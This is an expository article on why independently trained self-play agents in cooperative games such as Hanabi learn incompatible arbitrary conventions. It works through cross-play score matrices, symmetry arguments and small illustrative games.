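# Arbitrary conventions learned in self-play and their failure in cross-play

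## Hanabi, self-play and cross-play

Self-play trains artificial agents by having one learner control all the players of a game, or by having several players learn together. It has produced programs that beat the strongest people at Go and poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In cooperative games, where the players share a single score, agents from one training run often score near the maximum with copies of themselves but far lower with agents from another run of the same method. The usual explanation is that the agents in each run develop meanings for their actions that agents from other runs don't share. Much of the evidence comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards and depend on hints from their teammates.

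In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained twelve agents with the Simplified Action Decoder, a leading self-play method for Hanabi at the time. The agents averaged about 24 points out of 25 with their own copies, but under 3 points when paired with each other. The paper compares how one agent and its worst partner behaved after each kind of hint. One of the two used a hint of the fifth colour as a signal to discard the first card in the hand, while the other responded to that hint by playing the second card. Either convention works if both players share it. When these two play together, a hint meant to discard a spare card leads the partner to play a different card, which may not fit.

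### The rules of the game

The French designer Antoine Bauza published the card game Hanabi in 2010, and *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a test for machine learning. Two to five players form one team. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and a single 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each player holds four cards, or five in games of two or three players, and sees every hand except their own.

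On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint names a colour or a rank and points out every card of that kind in one teammate's hand, as in "your first and third cards are red". The teammate also learns that the other cards are not red. Each hint uses one of the team's eight information tokens, and nobody can hint when none are left. Discarding a card or completing a stack restores one token. A player may play any card, even one they know nothing about. If it is the next card in its stack, it stays there and the team scores a point. Otherwise, the team loses the card and one of its three lives. The game ends when the team finishes all five stacks, when it loses its third life, or one round after someone draws the last card.

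The maximum score is therefore 25. Researchers differ on how to score a game in which the team loses its third life. Bard and colleagues follow the published rules and give the team zero, while Hu and colleagues, in their games with people, let it keep the points already on the table. The choice hardly affects the scores of two agents that understand each other, because they seldom run out of lives. It can determine most of the score for a pair that misreads hints, so low scores from different studies may not be comparable.

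Hint tokens are scarce by design. Bard and colleagues count at most 29 hints in a game: eight from the starting tokens, up to 17 from discards and four from completed stacks. The team is trying to play 25 cards, and a player needs both colour and rank to identify a card for certain. One hint can apply to several cards, but hints still cannot fully describe every card the team must play. A team that wants a high score therefore has to convey more with each hint than its literal content.

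### More than the literal content

Suppose Alice and Bob have just started a two-player game and no cards have been played. Alice points to one of Bob's cards and says it is red. Bob sees no red cards in Alice's hand. Taken literally, the hint means his card could be any of the deck's ten red cards. Three of those are 1s, so the card is playable with probability 3/10. But Alice can see the card, and she used a hint token on it when only 1s could be played. If Bob assumes she had a reason, he plays it.

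His inference depends on how well he knows Alice's habits. She might use colour hints to mark cards worth keeping, and then the same hint could point to the red 5, which has no second copy. Both habits make sense, and a team can do well with either if both players share it.

Later in a game, the literal calculation uses more information. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) works through a position in which earlier hints have narrowed a card to a red or blue card of rank 2 to 5. The red stack stands at 1 and the blue stack at 3. The player can also see one copy each of the red 2, red 3, red 4 and blue 3 elsewhere. Eight unseen copies still fit the hints, and three of them, one red 2 and two blue 4s, are playable. On literal information alone, playing the card fails with probability 5/8.

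Fukushima and colleagues made this calculation for 9,017 plays in 425 recorded games between people. On each turn, they also identified the card in hand with the lowest literal risk. Those cards would have failed 15.6% of the time, while the cards people played failed 5.3% of the time. The players were getting information from their partners beyond what the hints literally said. It is harder to tell how much of it came from an agreed code, because a partner who simply prefers to hint playable cards gives the same kind of advantage. The games came from a website whose community publishes and teaches a system of conventions, so casual players probably rely less on reading hints this way.

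Experienced players can get two cards played with one hint token. In an example from Bard and colleagues, the first player tells the third that one of their cards is a 2. It is the red 2, and the red stack is still empty, but the third player will wrongly assume the card can be played. The second player, whose turn comes in between, sees the coming mistake and concludes that the hint only makes sense if the second player holds the red 1 in a predictable place, such as the newest position, and should play it now. Players call this move a finesse. It fails badly if the second player does not know which card to play.

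### Policies, seeds and conventions

A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick an action from what it has observed so far. In the agents discussed here, a neural network implements the rule. Training starts from random weights and makes the actions that led to higher scores more likely. The seed is the random number that determines the starting weights and the random choices made during the run. Agents trained by the same method with different seeds share the code, the game and every setting, so if they cannot work together, the cause cannot be a difference in design. Hu and colleagues made a looser comparison, because their twelve agents came from four network designs with three seeds each.

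The self-play score is the score that agents from the same training run get when they play together, and the cross-play score is the score that agents from separate runs get when they play together for the first time. Hu and colleagues posed the problem of finding a training method whose independently trained agents can work together when they first meet, which they call zero-shot coordination. Bard and colleagues had suggested an easier test, in which an agent first gets ten sample games that its future teammates played among themselves.

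The notion of a convention comes from philosophy, particularly David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969). *David Lewis On Convention* (2020), which disputes his analysis, summarises a convention as a regularity in behaviour, sustained by preferences and expectations, "that has a possible alternative". The alternative is the most important part of this definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) contrasts eating and sleeping, which everybody does but which are not conventions, with driving on the right in the United States. Driving on the left would work as well if everyone did it. A convention can also arise and last without anyone agreeing to it.

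In Hanabi, playing the second card whenever the partner names the fifth colour is a convention, because the colour has no connection with the second position and another colour or position would have worked equally well. Playing a card that hints have fully identified as the next in its stack looks similar to an observer, but it is not a convention because the rules alone make it a good move.

Lewis had groups in mind, but his account may also fit self-play, where one learner can fill every seat. *Convention for One Thought* (2026), a philosophical note on that account, argues that a single individual can form arbitrary conventions that coordinate past and future selves. Two copies of one policy face a similar problem, since each must act on signals that the other chose. Bard and colleagues caution that a learned policy contains no list of conventions, and that the word is a convenient shorthand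 for patterns an observer finds in its behaviour.

### Building a cross-play matrix

Researchers use a square table to summarise how well a set of agents work together, with one row and one column for each agent. In Hu and colleagues' layout, the row agent moves first, the column agent moves second, and each cell holds the pair's average score over 10,000 games. The diagonal cells, where an agent plays with a copy of itself, hold the self-play scores, and the rest hold the cross-play scores.

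Seating matters, because A moving first with B need not score the same as B moving first with A. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (the last word is the technical name for cooperative games in which players see different things), define the cross-play score of a pair as the average of both seatings. Write J(A, B) for the expected score when A takes the first seat and B the second. Then

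$$J_{XP}(A,B)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[J(A,B)+J(B,A)\right].$$

Bard and colleagues achieve the same thing by choosing the starting player at random in every game. In games with more than two players, they fill the remaining seats with copies of a single partner, so that poor coordination between unfamiliar partners doesn't lower the score of the agent being tested.

The scores in this example are invented:

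| First seat | A second | B second | C second |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 24 | 3 | 19 |
| **B** | 5 | 23 | 1 |
| **C** | 17 | 3 | 22 |

The self-play score is the mean of the diagonal, (24 + 23 + 22)/3 = 23. The formula gives scores of 4 for A and B, 18 for A and C, and 2 for B and C. The cross-play score is the mean of the six off-diagonal cells, 48/6 = 8. The difference between the two scores, here 15 points, is the usual measure of how far agents rely on private conventions.

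The mean of 8 describes a typical pair badly, because no pair in the table scores near it. A and C score fairly well together, while B scores poorly with both. Without B, the cross-play score would be 18. Hu and colleagues therefore report a second cross-play figure that leaves out the worst agent. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) goes further and uses the whole score matrix. It treats a convention as a set of policies that score well together, and sorts agents into such sets by comparing their rows. A and C would probably count as following one convention and B another. This use of "convention" is looser than Lewis's, since it depends only on scores and doesn't specify what any action means.

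The six off-diagonal cells come from only three training runs, and B appears in four of the cells, so they are not independent. Forkel and colleagues show that the off-diagonal mean is still an unbiased estimate, but the usual formula for its standard error is biased. They propose training fresh agents for every pair, which takes a lot of compute. One two-player Hanabi run took them more than 40 hours on a single GPU, and they used the usual formula for their own main Hanabi comparison, with four or five seeds per method. Very small error bars on cross-play scores are therefore somewhat suspect.

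### What a low score leaves open

A matrix of cross-play scores alone does little to show whether separate runs learn incompatible conventions, why they would, or how general the effect is. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) treats a drop in score when partners are swapped as a sign that a convention existed, but not of what it was or where in the game it operated. The drop may not even show that a convention existed, because an unfamiliar partner also leads an agent into positions it never reached in training, and it might play those badly whatever the hints meant. Telling these explanations apart requires examining what the agents do after particular hints.

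Hu and colleagues attribute these incompatible conventions to the interchangeable parts of a game. Swapping two colours throughout Hanabi changes neither the rules nor the score, so training that rewards only the joint score does not favour assigning a meaning to one colour over another, and separate runs can choose differently. This explains how incompatible conventions can arise, but it does not establish that self-play must produce them.

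Forkel and colleagues trained agents to play two-player Hanabi with an ordinary self-play method but raised its entropy coefficient, the weight on a bonus for keeping action choices random during training. Agents from separate runs then scored almost as well with each other as with copies of themselves. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports a similar result for driving, where agents from five seeds succeeded about as often with each other as with their own copies. Private codes may be less useful in traffic than in Hanabi, where hints are scarce. Language-model agents, by contrast, start with communication habits learned from human text. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tests them on Hanabi and on smaller games in which the players must agree on what a signal means.

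## Theory and small games: why self-play breaks ties arbitrarily

Hu and colleagues trace incompatible conventions to the interchangeable parts of a game. This is hard to check in Hanabi because nobody can list the game's best strategies or say which of them are equivalent. In games with only a few actions, a reader can calculate every score and follow the argument from the rules to the failure in cross-play.

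### Relabelling a game

A symmetry of a game is a relabelling that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged, such as swapping two Hanabi colours. Hu and colleagues also describe a robot on a grid with its goal in the middle of the room. Mirroring the room from left to right and swapping the commands "left" and "right" gives the robot the same task. Mirroring the room alone is not a symmetry, because the command that brought the robot closer to its goal would now take it away.

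The formal definition needs some notation. At each step the game is in a state $s$, which the players may see only in part. They choose a joint action $a$, one move for each player, and the game passes to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$. They receive observations $o$ with probability $O(o\mid s,a)$ and share a reward $R(s,a)$. The probability of starting in state $s$ is $b_0(s)$. A symmetry $\phi$ pairs every state, action and observation with a counterpart, one to one, so that in all cases

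$$P(\phi(s')\mid\phi(s),\phi(a))=P(s'\mid s,a),\qquad O(\phi(o)\mid\phi(s),\phi(a))=O(o\mid s,a),$$

$$R(\phi(s),\phi(a))=R(s,a),\qquad b_0(\phi(s))=b_0(s).$$

Hu and colleagues used the conditions on transitions, observations and rewards. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) adds the condition on starting states, as do Forkel and colleagues. Without it, a relabelling could turn a common starting position into an impossible one. Treutlein and colleagues also let a symmetry swap the players.

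A symmetry can relabel a policy as well. Write $\tau$ for everything a player has observed and done so far. The relabelled policy $\phi(\pi)$ makes the counterpart move in the counterpart situation:

$$\phi(\pi)(\phi(a)\mid\phi(\tau))=\pi(a\mid\tau).$$

If the original policy plays its second card after a blue hint, the version with red and blue swapped plays its second card after a red hint.

Suppose that both players switch to their relabelled policies. Take any complete game that the original pair might play, and relabel every step of it. The relabelled game has the same probability of starting, each move in it is as likely as before, and so is each new state and observation. It also pays the same rewards. Adding up over all possible games gives

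$$J(\phi(\pi_1),\phi(\pi_2))=J(\pi_1,\pi_2).$$

If a pair of policies earns the highest possible self-play score $J$, every relabelling of that pair earns it too. Policies that are unchanged by every relabelling are called symmetry-equivariant. A symmetry-breaking policy becomes a different policy under at least one relabelling, so an optimal symmetry-breaking policy always has at least one equally good alternative. Self-play maximises $J$, which is the same for both, so the run's starting weights and random choices determine which one it reaches.

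The equation holds only when both players relabel together. Cross-play can pair $\pi_1$ with $\phi(\pi_2)$, and the definition does not guarantee that this pair scores the same as $\pi_1$ with $\pi_2$.

Ties between best strategies also occur in poker, where they do little harm. In a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, any equilibrium strategy guarantees its player at least the value of the game against every opponent, so two programs that find different equilibrium strategies in separate runs both keep this guarantee. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, contrast this with a game in which two players earn 1 each if they choose the same letter, a or b, and nothing otherwise. Each letter is the best choice against a partner who also chooses it, but a player who learned one letter earns nothing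 with a partner who learned the other.

### Ten levers

Hu and colleagues use a larger version of the same problem. Two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers, and they score 1 point if they pull the same one. Since the levers are all alike, strangers can only pick at random, so they match with probability 1/10 and their expected score is 0.1.

Now suppose one of the ten levers pays 0.9 instead of 1. Strangers who try for the full point must guess among the other nine, so they score 1/9 on average, or about 0.11. If they both pull the 0.9 lever, they score 0.9 every time. That lever would be the better choice for strangers even if it paid only 0.2. Agents trained together in self-play can do better than 0.9 by settling on one of the other nine levers and collecting the full point.

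Hu and colleagues trained agents on this game with 30 seeds. They computed the gradient exactly instead of estimating it from sampled games, so differences between runs probably came from the starting policies. The self-play agents scored 1 point with their training partners but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs. Agents trained with Other-Play, a variant of self-play that relabels the game at random for each player, scored 0.9 with both kinds of partner.

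The levers are numbered inside the computer, and each keeps the same number in every run. Two programmers could agree that everyone pulls the lowest-numbered lever, but a team in self-play gets the same reward for any lever that pays 1 and learns nothing about how other teams use the numbers. People often solve such problems through shared associations. In a puzzle from the economist Thomas Schelling, two friends who have lost each other in New York must each guess where to go, and they can rely on places that both know to be famous. Hu and colleagues deliberately exclude such clues. In their setting, designers may agree on a training method but not on names for the actions, so only the structure of the game can guide the agents to the same choice.

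Training with a population of self-play agents would not teach a newcomer to pull the odd lever either, because none of those agents pull it. The newcomer does best by guessing among the other nine. Treutlein and colleagues use this case to distinguish learning to fit in with existing agents from training all the agents so that they can coordinate. Players can reach the 0.9 solution only if both look for a choice that strangers could agree on.

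### A safe action that self-play passes over

Forkel and colleagues analyse a game in which players lose points for a mismatch. The players simultaneously pick one of three actions each, and the table gives their joint score.

| | Partner picks 1 | Partner picks 2 | Partner picks 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pick 1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Pick 2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Pick 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Swapping actions 1 and 2 leaves the table unchanged, so they are interchangeable. Action 3 has no counterpart and scores 1 whatever the partner does. The two best self-play solutions are for both players to pick 1 and for both to pick 2, and each scores 2. When a player from one solution meets a player from the other, they score −2. In a large population split evenly between the two, the average is ½ × 2 + ½ × (−2) = 0. If everyone picked action 3, the average would be 1.

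Training can amplify a slight preference for one action over another. Suppose the partner picks action 1 with probability $p$, action 2 with probability $q$ and action 3 otherwise. The expected reward for action 1 is then $4(p-q)$ higher than for action 2. If the partner slightly favours action 1, it is the better of the two, and since both players learn, each reinforces the other's preference. A preference for action 2 grows in the same way.

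Action 1 beats the safe action only when $p$ is more than three times $q$, so the safe action is best while the partner divides evenly between 1 and 2. But two agents that learn together can easily drift away from the safe action. If the partner always picks it, every action has a payoff of 1, so a player loses nothing by trying something else. If both players then drift toward the same action, either 1 or 2, they reach the payoff of 2.

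When Forkel and colleagues trained agents on this game, the agents stopped breaking the tie at an entropy coefficient between 1.0 and 1.2, where the bonus for random choices became large enough to outweigh the payoff of 2.

### The cat and dog game

In the lever and three-action games, the players act without telling each other anything. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, designed a game that adds a signal. Forkel and colleagues use a version in which Alice sees a pet, a cat or a dog with equal probability, and Bob does not. Alice has four options:

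- switch a light on, which costs nothing
- leave the light off, which also costs nothing
- pay 3 points to remove a barrier, so that Bob sees the pet
- end the game for 1 point

Unless Alice ends the game, Bob either guesses the animal or takes 1 point without guessing. A guess scores 10 points if it is right and −10 if it is wrong.

One convention is that "on" means cat and "off" means dog, and the other is the reverse. Either gives the team 10 points every time. Swapping "on" and "off" throughout the game turns one convention into the other without changing any payoff. If Alice follows one and Bob follows the other, he guesses wrong every time and they score −10.

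Revealing the pet gives 10 − 3 = 7 and needs no convention, because Bob can see the animal. Researchers call this grounded play, meaning that Bob relies only on what the rules guarantee he can learn from Alice's action. Revealing is also the best option for players who treat the two light settings alike. If Alice is as likely to use "on" for a cat as for a dog, Bob learns nothing from the light, and a guess is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0. He does better to take the 1 point, so using the light is worth 1, the same as ending the game, compared with 7 for revealing.

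A team that trains together always scores higher by using the light than by revealing, because revealing carries a penalty, however small, and the light carries none. For strangers, revealing is the best option as long as the penalty is less than 9 points, at which point it earns no more than ending the game. Forkel and colleagues also study a version with a penalty of 8, in which revealing earns 2.

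The original game deducted 5 points for revealing and gave Bob 0.5 for declining to guess. Hu and colleagues trained ten pairs by self-play and then matched every Alice with every Bob. About half the matches scored 10 and the rest scored −10, in a checkerboard pattern. Revealing would have earned 5 in every match. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* reports that language models also choose clashing signals in the same version, although they have had no self-play training on it.

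### What strangers can expect to score

All these games follow one formula. Suppose there are $k$ equivalent conventions and a training run is equally likely to end in any of them. Two agents score $m$ if their conventions match and $u$ if they differ. Whatever convention the first agent has, the second has the same one with probability $1/k$, so the expected cross-play score is

$$\mathbb{E}[J_{XP}]=\frac{1}{k}\,m+\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)u.$$

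The self-play score is $m$, so the expected difference between self-play and cross-play is $(1-1/k)(m-u)$. This difference grows with the number of conventions and with the payoff lost in a mismatch. The last column of the table gives the best score strangers can get without trying to guess each other's convention.

| Game | $k$ | Matched | Mismatched | Expected cross-play | Best without a convention |
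|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equal levers | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ten levers, one paying 0.9 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.9 |
| Three actions | 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat and dog, reveal cost 3 | 2 | 10 | −10 | 0 | 7 |

With ten equal levers, strangers cannot beat 0.1 by any method, so a low cross-play score there reflects the game and not a mistake in training. In the other three games, agents could do far better with strangers by giving up a little of their self-play score: 0.1 in the other lever game, 1 in the three-action game and 3 in the cat and dog game. No policy that treats the interchangeable labels alike reaches the top self-play score in these games, so a method that maximises that score has to break the tie. In other games, such a policy may reach the top score or fall only slightly short of it. Forkel and colleagues' Hanabi agents scored almost as well with agents from other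 runs as with their own copies, which suggests that the shortfall is small in Hanabi.

The formula also assumes that every convention is equally likely, which is reasonable for conventions that differ only by a relabelling if the training method treats the labels alike. Hu and colleagues similarly argue that a method without access to labels must produce every relabelled version of a policy equally often. If some conventions are more common than others, two runs agree with probability $\sum_i p_i^2$, which is at least $1/k$, where $p_i$ is the share of runs that end in convention $i$. Even if 90% of runs in the cat and dog game chose the same code, two runs would agree 82% of the time and score 6.4 on average, less than the 7 from revealing. About 92% of runs would have to choose the same code for it to score higher than revealing with strangers.

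The average cross-play score from a small set of runs can also differ noticeably from the expected score. If ten agents in the cat and dog game split evenly between the two codes, each meets four partners with the same code and five with the other, so the average cross-play score is about −1.1 instead of 0.

Hu and colleagues treat the 120 permutations of Hanabi's five colours as the game's symmetries. Some policies have fewer than 120 versions. For example, if an agent treats one colour as special and the other four alike, only five versions exist, and two such agents choose the same special colour one time in five.

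Conventions can also overlap in part, which the formula does not account for. If agents attach the same five meanings to the five colours, each in its own order, two of them agree on every colour in one of 120 cases, on none in 44, and on one, two or three in the other 75. Averaged over all 120 cases, they agree on one colour. A pair that agrees on some colours could play several turns before losing a life to a hint they read differently. A typical Hanabi score between strangers therefore need not equal either of the formula's two values.

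### Tiny Hanabi

MacQueen and Wright tested this in a signalling game called Tiny Hanabi, which keeps little of Hanabi beyond the need to interpret a partner's action. A dealer picks hand A or hand B with equal probability, and only player 1 sees it. Player 1 then chooses one of two signals, either of which can stand for either hand. Players 2 and 3 each choose action a or b, and everyone earns 1 if both choices match the hand and 0 otherwise.

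MacQueen and Wright trained 30 teams by self-play, each from a different random starting point. They used counterfactual regret minimisation, which stores a table of every decision in the game and, over many rounds, gives more weight to actions that would have done better in earlier rounds. After 10,000 rounds, some teams had settled on one of the two codes and some on the other. When they mixed players from different teams, players with different codes failed to coordinate.

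They measured the damage by what they call vulnerability. Let $s$ be the strategies that a team learned, $s_i$ the part that belongs to player $i$, and $u_i$ that player's score. For a set $S'$ of strategies that new partners might use, the vulnerability of player $i$ is

$$\mathrm{Vul}_i(s,S')=u_i(s)-\min_{s'\in S'}u_i(s_i,s').$$

Vulnerability is the drop from a player's training score to its score with the worst partners in the set. The largest vulnerability across the 30 runs was about 1, which means that a player could lose its entire training score.

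MacQueen and Wright also prove an upper limit on vulnerability. They approximate a game by a collection of separate two-player contests, in each of which the two scores always add up to the same total. Let $\delta$ be the largest error in any player's score under this approximation, and let $\gamma$ be the most that a player could gain by changing strategy in one of the contests. With $n$ players,

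$$\mathrm{Vul}_i\le(n-1)\gamma+2\delta.$$

Each player is in at most $n-1$ contests. New opponents can lower the player's score by at most $\gamma$ in each, because their gain is the player's loss. The approximation can be off by $\delta$ for the training score and by another $\delta$ for the score with new opponents, so the player's total loss is at most $(n-1)\gamma + 2\delta$.

In Tiny Hanabi, $\delta$ was 0.5 and $\gamma$ was close to 0, so the limit is about 1, which matches the measured drop. This match means little, because scores in the game run from 0 to 1 and a limit of 1 rules nothing out. The approximation gave every outcome a score of 0.5, halfway between the true scores of 0 and 1, so no player could gain by changing strategy and the whole limit came from the approximation error. The evidence that the failure happens comes from the 30 runs.

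The limit is more informative when it is small. In three-player Leduc poker, a simplified card game, the same procedure gave an average $\delta$ of 0.009 and $\gamma$ of 0.004, and strategies from separate runs lost very little against each other. MacQueen and Wright write that both quantities were much higher in Tiny Hanabi, but the figures in their appendix support this only for $\delta$.

Vulnerability measures the loss with the worst partners, and the average loss is smaller. If players 2 and 3 come from the same run and player 1 from another, their codes match half the time, so the expected score is 0.5. If all three come from different runs and rely only on the signal, they share a code one time in four, so the expected score is 0.25. In general, $n$ players from separate runs all share one of $k$ equally likely conventions with probability $1/k^{\,n-1}$. Cross-play results for larger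 teams therefore depend heavily on whether researchers fill the remaining positions with copies of one agent or with agents from different runs.

### Conventions that no relabelling connects

The symmetry account covers conventions that turn into each other when someone swaps the labels, but some arbitrary conventions are not like this. One of the Hanabi agents that Hu and colleagues trained with Other-Play used every colour hint to tell its partner to play the fifth card. Swapping colours does not change this rule, because it treats all five colours alike, but the rule is still arbitrary, since the fourth card would have served as well.

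The 2021 paper gives a clearer example. In Hanabi, agents trained with Other-Play usually tell a partner to play a card by hinting its rank. Hu and colleagues trained another agent to use colour instead by rewarding colour hints early in training. Neither habit favours a particular colour. The Other-Play agents averaged 22.8 points with a rank-hinting partner from their own group of five, and 4.1 with the colour-hinting agent. Other differences between the agents may explain part of the drop, but it is far too large for the symmetry of the colours to be the only cause.

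Treutlein and colleagues prove that the problem can survive even when training accounts for every symmetry of a game. Their proof uses a two-round game with two levers. In each round, both players pull a lever, and they score 1 if the levers match and −1 if they don't. After the first round, each player sees which lever the other pulled.

Plain self-play can score 2 here by always pulling the same lever. Players who cannot agree on names for the levers have to choose at random in the first round, where they score 0 on average. If they match, they now have a lever they can both refer to, so in the second round they can both repeat it or both switch to the other one. Otherwise, they guess again.

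The rules "repeat" and "switch" are equally good when both players use the same one. Half the time the players match in the first round and score 1 + 1 = 2 in total. The other half of the time they score −1 in the first round and 0 on average in the second, so the expected total is ½ × 2 + ½ × (−1) = 0.5. If one player repeats and the other switches, a match in the first round guarantees a mismatch in the second. The total for these games falls from 2 to 0, and the expected total over all games falls to ½ × 0 + ½ × (−1) = −0.5.

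Renaming the levers does not turn "repeat" into "switch", because a player who pulls the same lever twice still does so under the new names. Both rules respect the symmetry of the game and are optimal under the Other-Play objective, but they are incompatible. A population split evenly between them averages 0 in cross-play, the same as players who guess at random in both rounds.

The split also appeared when Treutlein and colleagues trained 320 neural-network policies on the Other-Play objective for this game. Both rules came up about equally often, and policies from different runs were incompatible. In a second game, in which one player had an extra task, most runs reached the same solution even though the objective did not require it. So the equal odds in the formula need not hold for conventions that no relabelling connects, because the training method may favour one of them for reasons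 unrelated to its score.

They also tried to break the remaining ties on purpose. Each designer trains up to 32 policies, scores them with a random function that all the designers share, and keeps the highest-scoring one. Designers therefore tend to pick the same rule, and cross-play scores came close to the best possible. Treutlein and colleagues prove that an idealised version of this procedure is optimal when designers may share an algorithm but not labels.

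Treutlein and colleagues do not regard the shared random function as a real solution, because it is itself an arbitrary convention, only agreed at an earlier stage. They suggest that designers should be free to share general ideas about how to train agents, but not code, parameters or random seeds. They admit the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague. A preference for simple rules might count as a general idea, and it would favour "repeat". In the game with the extra task, the best policies under the Other-Play objective have one particular player change levers after a mismatch. Treutlein and colleagues see no good reason to choose one player over the other, and would prefer both to guess again, even though that scores less.

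Treutlein and colleagues suggest that ties of this kind may explain why the basic version of Other-Play still scored about 8 points lower in Hanabi cross-play than in self-play. Hu and colleagues' own results suggest that training is at least part of the cause. When they added a side task of predicting whether each of the agent's cards is playable, the difference shrank to about 2 points, although the game's rules and symmetries were unchanged.

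## Cross-play score matrices in Hanabi

In Hanabi, unlike in the lever games, researchers have to train agents, pair them and record the scores. The averages they report depend on which agents they include in the matrix, how those agents differ, and how they score a lost game.

### Eleven agents in 2019

Bard and colleagues included two cross-play matrices when they proposed Hanabi as a test. Most of the agents came from an actor-critic method they call ACHA, in which one output of a neural network chooses the moves and another estimates the points still to come. For the two-player game, they ran ACHA 50 times with the same settings and took the ten agents with the highest scores at the end of training. The eleventh was the best agent from Rainbow, a method that learns a value for each possible move. They included only one Rainbow agent because separate runs ended in nearly identical strategies.

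Each pair played 1,000 games with a random starting player. Every agent averaged 20 points or more with a copy of itself. Scores dropped sharply when different agents played together, and some agents scored essentially zero with every other agent. Because the starting player was random, the cell for agents 3 and 7 describes the same team as the cell for agents 7 and 3, so the 110 off-diagonal cells cover 55 pairs, each measured twice.

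For the four-player matrix, Bard and colleagues took the ten best of 30 ACHA runs and again added a Rainbow agent. The row agent filled one seat, and three copies of the column agent filled the others. Mirrored cells therefore describe different teams. For example, one has a single copy of agent 3 with three copies of agent 7, and the other has the reverse. Three of the four players shared all their conventions, but scores still fell sharply when the fourth was a different agent. All four players share the same hint tokens and three lives, so one player who misreads hints can lose the game for everyone.

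### Twelve agents in 2020

In Hu and colleagues' matrix for the Simplified Action Decoder, the agents are stronger and the drop from self-play to cross-play is larger. The twelve agents averaged 23.97 when paired with copies of themselves and 2.52 when paired with each other, or 3.02 without the worst agent.

These agents differ in network shape as well as seed. The four shapes have one or two ordinary layers before the layers that carry memory from turn to turn, with or without a connection that bypasses the memory layers. Each shape has three seeds, so only 12 of the 66 possible pairs share a shape. The 2.52 therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the seed, and the agents might score higher if only the seed varied. Hu and colleagues mention a released self-play agent, picked for its cross-play score, that averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in seed.

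The worst agent's average cross-play score also follows from the two averages. The full matrix has 132 off-diagonal cells, which total about 333 points. Without the worst agent, 110 cells remain, which total about 332. The 22 cells that involve the worst agent therefore average less than 0.1 points, although that agent scored about 24 with a copy of itself.

The remaining pairs did not all fail equally badly. Hu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.34 for the 2.52 average. If they used the usual formula, which divides the standard deviation by the square root of the number of cells, the standard deviation was about 3.9. Because scores cannot go below zero, a standard deviation that large is possible only if at least one cell is above 8, so some pairs evidently got part of the way through a game together.

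### Larger matrices in 2025 and 2026

Forkel and colleagues built a matrix of 40 two-player agents for each of three network types, with four seeds at each of ten entropy coefficients from 0.01 to 0.10. All the agents learned with independent PPO, a standard self-play method, and played greedily, always taking their most probable action. The rows are sorted by entropy coefficient, so agents with similar training settings are next to each other.

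This makes groups of compatible agents easy to see. Agents with high enough coefficients worked well together even if their coefficients differed slightly, and they form a large block of high scores in the matrix. For networks that remember only their last observation, the block starts at much higher coefficients. The earlier paper by Hu and colleagues has a small block of the same kind in its Other-Play matrix, where the three agents with the simplest network worked together almost perfectly.

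Forkel and colleagues also average each four-by-four block into a single number. This makes the trend with entropy clear, but an average can hide very different scores within a block, as it did for agents A, B and C in the introduction. Their full matrices show the score for each pair.

| Matrix | Agents | What differs between agents | Games per cell | Score for a lost game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
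| Bard and colleagues, two players | 10 ACHA, 1 Rainbow | Seed, and method for Rainbow | 1,000 | 0 |
| Bard and colleagues, four players | 10 ACHA, 1 Rainbow | Seed, and method for Rainbow | 1,000 | 0 |
| Hu and colleagues | 12 | Seed and network shape | 10,000 | No stated rule, probably 0 |
| Forkel and colleagues, two players | 40 per network type | Seed and entropy coefficient | 5,000 | No stated rule, probably 0 |

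### What a lost game is worth

Suppose a pair loses its third life in a fraction $q$ of its games, with an average of $s$ points on the table. In the games it finishes, it averages $f$ points. If a lost game counts as zero, the pair's average score is $(1-q)f$. If the team keeps its points, the average is $(1-q)f+qs$. The difference, $qs$, can be larger than $(1-q)f$ when the two agents were trained separately.

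Hu and colleagues' games between people and a self-play agent show roughly how much the scoring rule can change the average. The teams lost their third life in 85% of games and averaged 9.15 points under a rule that let them keep the points they had already scored. If lost games had counted as zero, the average could have been at most 0.15 × 25 = 3.75, with a perfect score in every other game.

Bard and colleagues give a team zero if it runs out of lives, and they report that this choice had a considerable effect in their tests with unfamiliar partners. Much of the earlier research on Hanabi, including a 2018 competition between programs, let such teams keep their points, so its scores for mixed teams are not comparable with those of Bard and colleagues.

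Hu and colleagues state a rule only for their games with people. Their matrix probably used the zero rule, because the worst agent's average is too low for a rule that lets teams keep their points. At the start of a game, 15 of the 50 cards are playable, so three blind plays would all fail only about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34), and a team that kept its points would usually have at least one. Misread hints can lead to worse choices than blind play, but it is hard to see how they could keep an average below 0.1. Forkel and colleagues do not state a rule, and the same argument applies to their four-player teams trained with a low entropy coefficient, which averaged 0.31.

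Under the zero rule, two agents that understand most of each other's hints but lose their last life with 15 cards on the table score the same as a pair that fails within a few turns. A score near zero therefore means that the pair almost always lost all its lives, but the two agents may still have had some conventions in common.

### Weak agents

Low cross-play scores could also come from agents that play badly. In Bard and colleagues' experiment, about a third of the 50 two-player ACHA runs got stuck below 15 points. Including those agents in the matrix would have lowered the cross-play average even without any clash of conventions. Bard and colleagues avoided this by using only the ten best runs.

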